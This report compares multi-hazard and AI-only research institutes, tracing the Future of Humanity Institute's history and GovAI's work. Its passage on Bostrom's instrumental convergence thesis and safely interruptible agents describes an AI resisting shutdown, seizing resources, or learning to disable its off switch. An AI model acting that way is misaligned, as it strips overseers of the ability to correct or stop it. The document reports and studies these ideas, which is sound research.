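# Research institutes that study many catastrophic risks and institutes that study only AI: what each produced

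## Two kinds of institute and how to compare them

Over the past 25 years, philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers have set up organisations to study dangers that could kill or permanently cripple humanity. Multi-hazard institutes study artificial intelligence (AI) alongside other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, while AI-only institutes study only the safety or governance of AI. Both kinds have published research on AI and tried to influence what governments and companies do about it. People who want to fund work on AI or make a career of it therefore have to choose between them, and it is not obvious which kind would achieve more with their money or time.

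People have worried about humans causing their own extinction since the first nuclear weapons, but research on the subject is much more recent. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's two central terms to a 2002 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and a 2008 volume he co-edited. It names four institutes that grew out of these ideas: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Research on AI risk has partly separate origins. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer, begins its history of the field with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outside any university. Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell later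 brought the argument to academic audiences.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or severe harm to a large share of humanity, whether or not it threatens extinction. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover. Jehn and colleagues report that similar definitions are common. Their examples of existential catastrophe include a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting world dictatorship, both of which people could survive.

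Not everyone defines the term this way. When the US Congress ordered an assessment of such risks in December 2022, it limited "existential risk" in the U.S. Code to outcomes that end in human extinction. Under that definition, permanent rule by AI systems over living people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Philosophers also disagree about the definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys rival versions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. A wider definition gives an institute more reason to study hazards that would kill very many people but not everyone.

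Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word for a system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment research includes work on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. AI governance is research and advice on the laws, institutions and company practices that steer AI.

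Much recent work in both areas concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. An AI company's safety framework is a published set of rules that states which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Governance researchers care about it because governments can count and control chips more easily than ideas.

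Field-building means creating a research area by training people, funding work, holding meetings and setting agendas. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is a unit of staffing equal to one person working full time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE.

### Twelve organisations

The table classifies each organisation by the subjects it has set out to cover, not by how much of its work concerns AI. Ten of the founding years come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a survey of the field posted on a web forum. The survey does not list RAND or the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

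| Organisation | Founded | Home | Remit | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005; closed 2024 | University of Oxford | Many risks | Academic research |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018 | Inside FHI until 2021, now a non-profit | AI only | Governance research, training |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Berkeley, California | AI only | Alignment theory, now advocacy |
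| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | AI only | Alignment research |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | University of Cambridge | Many risks | Academic research |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2011 | United States, non-profit | Many risks | Risk analysis |
| RAND | 1948 | Santa Monica, California | Public policy in general | Research for governments |
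| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | 2019 | London | Many risks | Policy advice |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | United States, non-profit | Many risks | Campaigns and grants |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | 2022 | San Francisco | AI only | Research, field-building, advocacy |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2021 | Berkeley, California | AI only | Alignment theory |
| METR | 2023 | Berkeley, California | AI only | Capability evaluations |

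Several of these entries are hard to compare with the others. RAND is a general think tank that was advising the US government on defence decades before anyone spoke of existential risk. It belongs among the multi-hazard institutes because its staff assess catastrophic risks, including AI, but only the teams that do this work can fairly be compared with an institute of a dozen people. FLI covers several hazards but mainly campaigns and makes grants, so when Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, most of the resulting papers were bound to come from researchers elsewhere.

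CSER counts as a multi-hazard institute because its remit has always been existential risk in general. However, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes it as founded with the dangers of AI as its main topic, which would make it close to an AI-only institute when it began.

The AI-only institutes also differ from one another. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI twice, as a technical research group that stopped in 2024 and as an advocacy group that began the same year. It also splits CAIS between research and advocacy. Comparing the two kinds of institute can easily turn into comparing researchers with campaigners, or universities with charities.

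### What breadth and specialisation might each do

The breadth hypothesis holds that an institute that studies many hazards is more likely to notice a neglected one early, because it keeps asking which danger deserves attention next. It also holds that such an institute can borrow methods developed for nuclear weapons or disease, such as ways of estimating rare events or verifying a treaty. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the first claim. In this account, the institute would find an overlooked topic, shelter it until researchers could show progress, attract people to it, and then move on to another. AI emerged as a topic this way, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

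Sandberg worked at the institute, though, and warns that the history is not free of bias. MIRI was also founded in 2000, five years before FHI, and has focused on AI throughout, so breadth cannot be necessary for getting to AI risk early. The hypothesis has to be weakened to say that breadth raises the odds of getting there early, or that it helps once a topic needs a respectable institution to host it.

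According to the specialisation hypothesis, an AI-only institute gains technical depth, responds faster when a new model or law appears, and hires more easily because applicants know what the work is. Transformer's reporting supports the point about speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier. Hiring is also quick within a circle of people who know each other. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, found it far easier to take on people already in that circle than to check a stranger. The drawback is that a small group of friends, colleagues and funders can become insular and mistake its shared opinions for findings.

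But Transformer compares non-profits with universities, which is different from comparing AI-only institutes with multi-hazard ones. CHAI studies only AI and is part of a university, while GCRI studies many risks and is not part of one. When GovAI relaunched as a non-profit, it kept its mission and core research, and attributed its plans for more field-building to the flexibility of the new structure. At least some of the speed that people credit to specialisation may come from being free of university administration.

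Better evidence on the general question comes from mathematics. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment, because the collapse abruptly sped up some areas of theoretical mathematics and left others much as they were. They sorted mathematicians into specialists, who published in a narrow area, and generalists, who published across several. They then compared the two groups' publications, weighted by citations, before and after 1989 in the fast and the slow areas.

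In the slow areas specialists fell behind, producing about 22 per cent less than generalists after 1989. In the fast areas their output relative to generalists was about 83 per cent higher than in the slow areas, which works out at a lead of roughly 43 per cent. In Teodoridis and colleagues' explanation, specialists in slow areas use up the promising combinations of ideas in their own field, while generalists bring in new ones from elsewhere. In fast areas, only people who know the field well can see at once what new results make possible. Specialists in the fast areas also became more sought after as collaborators, which is relevant to the claim about hiring. The effect did not depend on Soviet émigrés competing for jobs, since it also held among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of that sort.

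This is a study of individuals, and its finding may not apply to institutes, because a multi-hazard institute can employ a specialist in AI, as several have. Still, the finding suggests that both hypotheses could be right at different times. Breadth may have helped while AI risk was a slow-moving subject with few researchers, and specialisation may have helped once new models began to appear every few months. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates the turning point in the number of technical organisations to around 2020. If this is right, when an institute did its work should predict its success about as well as its remit does. The two will be hard to separate, because most of the AI-only institutes in the table are young.

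### Four yardsticks and a test of usefulness

Publications are the easiest output to count, but the counts are especially prone to error. Jehn and colleagues searched a large catalogue for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", but they point out that the relevant literature extends well beyond documents that use those terms. An evaluation of a model's hacking ability, for example, may use neither. AI-only researchers also post a good deal of work on preprint servers and on forums such as LessWrong, and citation counts miss most of it. Any count based on journals will therefore overstate how much the university institutes produced relative to the AI-only ones.

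Policy influence here means influence on laws, official guidance, international statements and the rules that AI companies set for themselves. It includes private decisions as well as public ones, so a company delaying a model because of an outside test and a legislature passing an amendment both count.

Staff counts are rough estimates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used an AI search tool to help find organisations, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each one worked on AI safety. It listed CHAI at 10 full-time equivalents, but a reader who worked there replied that 18 was closer for technical staff alone. Another reader, from a Cambridge centre listed at 25, thought that perhaps a quarter of its staff did relevant work. Errors this large can exceed the difference between two small institutes. They are worst at multi-hazard institutes, where someone has to guess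 what share of each person's time goes to AI.

The last point of comparison is methods, meaning whether people at an institute argue from philosophy, prove theorems, run experiments on models, interview experts or draft legislation. Nobody can score methods, but comparing them is the only direct check on the breadth hypothesis's claim about borrowing. If the AI work of multi-hazard institutes uses nothing that came from the study of other hazards, that half of the hypothesis fails.

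None of these measures shows by itself that the work did any good. A workable test is to call a piece of work useful if others built on it or if it changed a decision. Building on a paper means using its method, data or concepts, not just citing it. Work changed a decision only if the decision would otherwise have gone differently. The best evidence of this is a decision-maker who names the work as a reason. The next best is a distinctive phrase or threshold from the work that reappears in an official text. A report coming out shortly before a law is only weak evidence. The test favours older work, which others have had longer to use, and it misses cases where the work prevented a bad decision.

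### Assigning credit

Even when a piece of work passes the test, it can be hard to decide which institute to credit. CLTR published *Future Proof*, a 2021 set of recommendations on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Its lead author was Toby Ord of FHI, and it had contributors from CSER and GovAI, so four of the twelve organisations can claim credit for it. Counting it once for each organisation inflates the total, and giving each a quarter of the credit assumes that they contributed equally.

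Some institutes began inside others. GovAI started within FHI in 2018 and became independent in 2021, so its early papers are the work of an AI-only team that a multi-hazard institute housed and funded. METR started as a project of ARC. One can argue that FHI's breadth helped it see that AI governance needed a team, or that specialisation explains what the team did next, but the papers don't show which mattered more. The clearest approach is to assign each work to the team whose members did it, record the parent institute beside it, and treat the founding of the team as a separate achievement in field-building.

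People also move between institutes, and often hold two posts at once. In August 2025 GovAI listed Lennart Heim, a compute researcher then employed at RAND, as an adjunct fellow. It listed a former GovAI scholar, who had joined METR's policy staff, as an affiliate. Its board included Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at Cambridge. An idea that Heim formed at GovAI and published at RAND would count as a success for RAND, a multi-hazard institute. The community is so close-knit that *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk research and AI safety as strands of a single intellectual culture. Because the twelve organisations share that culture, their results are not independent.

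Much of the commentary comes from inside the same circle. The review by Jehn and colleagues has nine authors, three of whom have posts at CSER, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Both may still be right, but praise from within the circle is weaker evidence than adoption by someone outside it.

Coefficient Giving is also the largest complication in comparing the institutes' funding. It had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page. It has also made grants to FHI, MIRI, CHAI, CAIS and RAND. By Transformer's count, it has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. If a donor that supports both kinds of institute decides to spend more on AI, the AI-only institutes can take the whole increase without changing what they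 do. Their growth would then reflect the donor's judgement about which risk matters most, and would be little evidence of whether specialists do better work.

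## Future of Humanity Institute (many risks)

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at the University of Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding and lasted almost nineteen years. Nick Bostrom, who founded and directed it, wanted a few philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to work full-time on large questions about humanity's future. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, paid for it out of a gift of more than £70 million to the university. FHI is a natural test of the breadth hypothesis because its staff's method was to move from one neglected subject to the next.

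### From human enhancement to AI

FHI's first large project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. FHI took part from 2006 to 2008 and worked on ways of improving people's mental abilities, which had little to do with AI. Its researchers also studied catastrophic risks, and AI was one of several topics at their 2008 conference on the subject. By 2010, according to Sandberg, who worked on enhancement himself, the staff had come to think that enhancement would matter little in the coming years compared with AI or global catastrophes. The academic debate about enhancement had also settled into fixed positions.

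FHI's focus shifted to AI within about two years. Bostrom was planning a book on existential risk, and its AI chapter grew into a separate book. As it grew, a study group at FHI discussed the drafts and also wrote papers. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference on AI, where participants received an early manuscript of the book and heard a talk by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new company DeepMind. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

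In *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, Bostrom argued that people may one day build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could be very hard to control. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) quotes Sam Altman, who later headed OpenAI, calling it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI.

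This history gives the breadth hypothesis some support, though less than it first appears to. FHI's remit let its staff compare subjects and move to a different one, whereas a centre for the ethics of enhancement would have had no reason to abandon enhancement. But AI was an old interest of Bostrom, FHI's director, and the staff did not find it by surveying hazards. In 1997 he had written a paper on when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI, which he put between 2004 and 2024. In the same decade he joined the Extropians, an online group of enthusiasts for radical technology whose members included Eliezer Yudkowsky. A narrower institute under Bostrom might have reached AI sooner.

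Not all of FHI's breadth was deliberate, and some of it may have reflected what different funders wanted. Sandberg quotes an online comment saying that FHI's early topics were scattered because it lacked unrestricted money, so staff had to seek academic grants and do less relevant work in return. Between 2013 and 2016, the reinsurer Amlin funded research on how insurers' shared catastrophe models might all fail together. Sandberg considers this work useful but not a natural fit for FHI.

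### Why a capable machine might be dangerous

Two of the best-known ideas in *Superintelligence* come from Bostrom's 2012 paper *The superintelligent will*. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an extremely capable system could have almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a few intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. A system can seldom reach its goal once it is switched off, and it can usually do more with more computers, money and materials. It may therefore resist shutdown and gather resources even though nobody asked it to. Bostrom's example was a machine assigned to improve a paperclip factory's output that ends up turning the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

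Orthogonality undermines the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and do it. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect harm even from goals that look innocent. Neither thesis gives a probability of harm, since the first concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build, and the second matters most for systems that plan far ahead to reach a fixed goal. FHI did not invent the whole argument. Stephen Omohundro had described similar drives in 2008, and Sandberg claims only that FHI formalised discussions already under way among the few people working on AI safety.

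Armstrong and others then looked for safer designs. One was an "oracle", a system that people keep isolated and use only to answer questions. Armstrong also co-wrote an early paper on corrigibility with MIRI researchers. In *Safely interruptible agents* (2016), he and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied a narrower version of the corrigibility problem. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If a supervisor keeps stopping it in the middle of a rewarding task, it may learn to avoid the supervisor or disable the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong defined what it means for interruptions not to distort an agent's learning, and proved that some standard algorithms already meet the definition. The proof is about learning, so it offers less reassurance about a system that already understands what the switch does and plans around it.

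Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought his colleagues were worrying about the wrong kind of AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many tasks don't need an agent with its own goals. Companies could instead build a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job, and get most of the promised benefits of superintelligence with fewer of the dangers. He also thought this was closer to how engineers and firms work. In Ough's book, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute similarly calls the paperclip style of forecast outmoded, because AI seems to be heading towards many systems instead of one. Baum allowed that AI might develop differently, and to some extent it has, since developers now run language models as agents, alone or in large teams. Drexler and Baum were right to expect many systems, but many of these systems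 pursue goals, as Bostrom feared.

### A model of the race

FHI's most precise contribution to AI governance is a game theory paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It models what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting safety.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. When *µ* is large, skill counts for more than corner-cutting. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins,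 and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. Against this gain of *εse*/*µ* it must set a cost of *ε*/*n*, which is the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the one-in-*n* chance that it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance at

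*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. No team can then do better by changing its own choice alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). It rises with enmity and with the number of teams, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. The strongest team still wins, so the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, a close race is more dangerous because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. If it is ahead by *∆*, the runner-up can overtake it only by being less safe than the leader by more than *∆*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *∆*/*e* (or 1, if that is lower), at which overtaking is no longer worth the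 risk to the runner-up.

Putting *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 into these formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both patterns have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when everything is public and 78 per cent when teams know only about themselves. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk slightly, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak. The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they have private or public information.

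Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favouring technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. They also see a case for secrecy in some conditions, although secrecy makes trust harder to build. The model is too simple to support much more than this. It has no regulator, the teams agree about how dangerous their work is, and safety and speed trade off at a fixed rate. The model does show that a race can end badly even if every team understands the danger and none wants a disaster.

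The paper is also evidence on whether an institute that studies many risks can apply ideas from one to another. Its result about information is an example of what Bostrom had called an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm. The concept came from thinking about risks in general, and FHI's biosecurity researchers later applied it to biotechnology as well. But FHI shares credit for the paper with MIRI, which studies only AI. According to MIRI's *New Paper* announcement, Carl Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow at MIRI.

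### Surveys and a benchmark

FHI also asked AI researchers when they expected machines to reach human-level intelligence. Sandberg says the institute pioneered systematic surveys of this kind, beginning in 2011, though Baum and two co-authors published an expert assessment that year. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow human-level machines within thirty years.

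*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey that drew the most attention. It went out in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The central question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This was a harder test than Müller and Bostrom's, which required only that a machine do most jobs as well as a typical person. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by about 2061. The median respondent put the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. Almost half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12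 per cent wanted less.

The answers depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about machines doing every occupation, instead of every task, the date given a 50 per cent chance moved from 45 years away to 122. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the answers should have been closer if respondents had settled views. Forecasts also varied by region, with respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expecting high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74. The low response rate is less of a worry because the researchers who did not reply were similar to those who did in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin.

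Later rounds gave earlier dates. The combined forecast put the 50 per cent point at 2060 in the 2022 survey, hardly different from the first survey, and at 2047 a year later, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports from 1,714 answers to the question. The date for the full automation of jobs was still much later, at 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It also describes a separate 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. Sandberg himself doubts that surveys forecast well and values them more as a record of what the field believes. By that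 standard the 2016 survey was useful, because it showed that concern about extinction was not confined to a few philosophers.

Some of FHI's later work tested real systems. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the survey, helped create TruthfulQA (2021), a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. A language model that learned by imitating human writing may repeat these misconceptions, and the benchmark measures how well it avoids doing so. Ough reports that major developers still use it.

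Credit for reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to assign. In this technique, people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Every major language model now relies on it. Jan Leike helped to develop it after a period at FHI. Ough's book names both Leike and Paul Christiano, but the magazine version, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, mentions only Leike. In either case, the technique is better evidence of the people FHI attracted than of what it produced.

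### Work on other hazards

AI was never the only subject studied at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Its own list of key papers has 17 on AI safety and governance, 15 on existential and catastrophic risk in general and four on biological risk, as well as others on subjects from ethics to extraterrestrial life. Of the 26 technical reports in FHI's *Archived Papers*, only about eight are plainly about AI. However, 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* describes FHI as an organisation focused on the existential risks of AI.

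Much of the general work was about how to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when a calculation gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be far larger. If physicists put the risk of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious error, then their figure is a poor guide to the real risk. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to set an upper limit on how often natural hazards could wipe out humanity, and their result made a strong case that the dangers people create are greater.

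The biosecurity work was more immediately useful to officials. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that advised several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Brauner and colleagues published an influential paper in Science estimating how well different government measures had worked against the virus. Other researchers catalogued human-caused exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, and studied how investigators might trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it.

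Some researchers worked on more than one hazard. John Salvatier worked on both the 2016 AI survey and the COVID-19 paper, and Brauner later helped with the 2023 AI survey. Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung, from FHI's AI governance team, co-wrote a paper on tracing pathogens. This is better evidence for the breadth hypothesis than the origin of *Superintelligence* is, though skilled people seem to have moved between subjects more than any general theory of catastrophe did. Some joint projects, including a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, also involved people outside FHI.

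FHI had the most success with politicians when it spoke about existential risk as a whole. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) surveyed the main dangers for general readers, and Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations in 2021. Ord also advised the UN Secretary-General's office, and FHI helped to write *Future Proof*, the British resilience report. Johnson's quotation does not show that Ord's work changed any decision, but no head of government quoted any of FHI's technical papers on AI.

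### Staff, money and the closure

FHI began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. According to Sandberg's figures, its main funders gave a little over £4 million between 2005 and 2016, with 60 per cent coming from Martin's school at Oxford and 20 per cent each from Amlin and private donors. The sums grew after *Superintelligence*. In 2015, FHI's researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, in the grant round that Musk's gift supported, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for work on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the latter about three times the institute's main income over its first decade. Open Philanthropy had given more than $20 million in total by July 2022, according to the EA Forum.

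Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, many on contracts of two or three years. Bostrom used short contracts to take chances on unusual people, and FHI offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of them. Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, had too few administrators to handle so much hiring, and in 2020 it froze hiring and fundraising.

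FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. Sandberg records that after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Jan Kulveit, who had led the COVID-19 forecasting project, wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. A donor offered the money, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers.

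Ough's account is more favourable to the faculty than Sandberg's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail against the rules, and by all accounts Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. FHI once asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was badly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the training programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for delegating poorly and putting his own research before the institute's standing in Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics, but he omits the letter and what followed it.

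In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, at age 23. He had learned that the critic Émile P. Torres was likely to release it. In it he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He repudiated the email in an accompanying apology, which some of his staff found inadequate. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

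Bostrom told Ough that the university gave lack of administrative capacity as its reason and denied that the email played any part. Oxford has not contradicted him, and its public statement mentions only a regular review of research structures. The timing roughly fits his account, since the freeze came more than two years before the email surfaced, and by June 2022 the headcount had already fallen to its 2017 level. But the scandal is unlikely to have helped FHI when it most needed support. The faculty's side is still largely missing. Its chair declined to speak to Ough, most of Ough's sources had worked at FHI, and the magazine that published his article takes money from Open Philanthropy.

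FHI's range of subjects contributed to its trouble, but its unwillingness to behave like part of a university probably did more damage. It employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, and being in a philosophy faculty made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. Yet its governance team, which worked only on AI, left in 2021 to escape the same restrictions. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied equally large questions in a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI in the same faculty.

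### The critics

Some of FHI's critics object to its whole moral outlook. Torres and others argue that longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority today, has its roots in eugenics, and they took the 1996 email as confirmation. Cherwell, the student newspaper, reported the closure under the headline *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. FHI's early work on enhancement makes the connection easy to draw. However, the charge concerns motives, and the validity of the racing model or the survey results doesn't depend on who produced them.

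Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and that it was a mistake to treat existential risks such as AI, pandemics and climate change as separate categories. She thought researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce all of these dangers. This matters for the comparison with AI-only institutes because, if she is right, FHI was closer to a group of specialists than to an institute that made full use of its breadth. *Racing to the Precipice* partly answers her objection, because its model of incentives applies to any technology race with a large prize for the winner. FHI usually replied that studying institutions and incentives was worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institute.

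*Superintelligence* may also have encouraged the race that Bostrom feared. Ough suggests that company leaders such as Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom says it is too early to tell whether FHI succeeded. Ough guesses that the world would have invented AI governance without FHI, but would have recognized the dangers later and with fewer people trained to deal with them.

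## Centre for the Governance of AI (AI only)

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the only one of the twelve organisations to have worked both inside and outside a multi-hazard institute. According to Sandberg, the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set it up, and it became FHI's largest team before leaving Oxford in 2021. Comparing GovAI's work before and after 2021 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how an institute's breadth affects its work.

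Comparing the team's work before and after it left FHI in 2021 can show whether a multi-hazard host helped or hindered a group of specialists, but not whether the same people would have done better as generalists, because they studied only AI at FHI too. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as the centre's first full year as an independent organisation, so it presumably relied on another body for legal and financial administration for part of the time after leaving FHI.

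### Work inside FHI

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) was mostly a list of questions in three groups. One group concerned the technology, such as how fast AI might advance and what it would need. Another concerned the politics of how companies, governments and the public would compete or cooperate over AI. The last concerned what institutions people would choose if they could cooperate. Sandberg writes that with the agenda and the new programme the field had "a name, a plan, and a home". This succeeded in building the field, since dozens of people now work full-time on questions Dafoe listed.

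In the same year Jeffrey Ding published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which drew on Chinese-language sources that few Western analysts read. Ding compared China with the United States on hardware, data, research talent and commercial activity, and concluded that China's overall capacity was about half as great. Sandberg credits the report with correcting several common misconceptions about the rivalry. The report mattered for the racing problem that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled, because a government that overestimates its rival may cut corners needlessly.

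The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI company to give away a share of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. Signing costs a company little while such profits are improbable, but the promise still binds it if they arrive, when keeping it would be expensive. Sandberg calls the proposal influential but names no company that adopted it.

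Some of the team's early work drew on the history of another hazard, nuclear weapons. In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe published a study of the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, looking for lessons about controlling AI. In 2022, after leaving FHI, GovAI published a similar study by Toby Ord on the development of the atomic bomb.

### After the split

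GovAI's commentary increased mainly in 2023, not as soon as it became independent. Its website lists one piece from 2021, two from 2022 and eleven from 2023. The count is only a rough guide to GovAI's visibility, because these are short articles and a new organisation needs time to hire. But the jump came just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when governments suddenly wanted advice. The 2023 articles include proposals for sharing information between AI companies and the British government, for an international body to certify compliance with AI standards, and for the first global AI safety summit.

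The best known publication of that year is *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose lead author was GovAI's Markus Anderljung. It defines frontier models as those that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and gives three reasons why they are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a regulator cannot rely on what the developer set out to build. Safeguards on a released model may fail against determined users. Capabilities also spread, because people can steal, copy or reproduce a model.

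Anderljung and his co-authors argued that a regulator would need a process for setting safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing (through registration and reporting), and enforcement powers, which might extend to licensing. They also suggested, as first standards, that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the decision to release on the results, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

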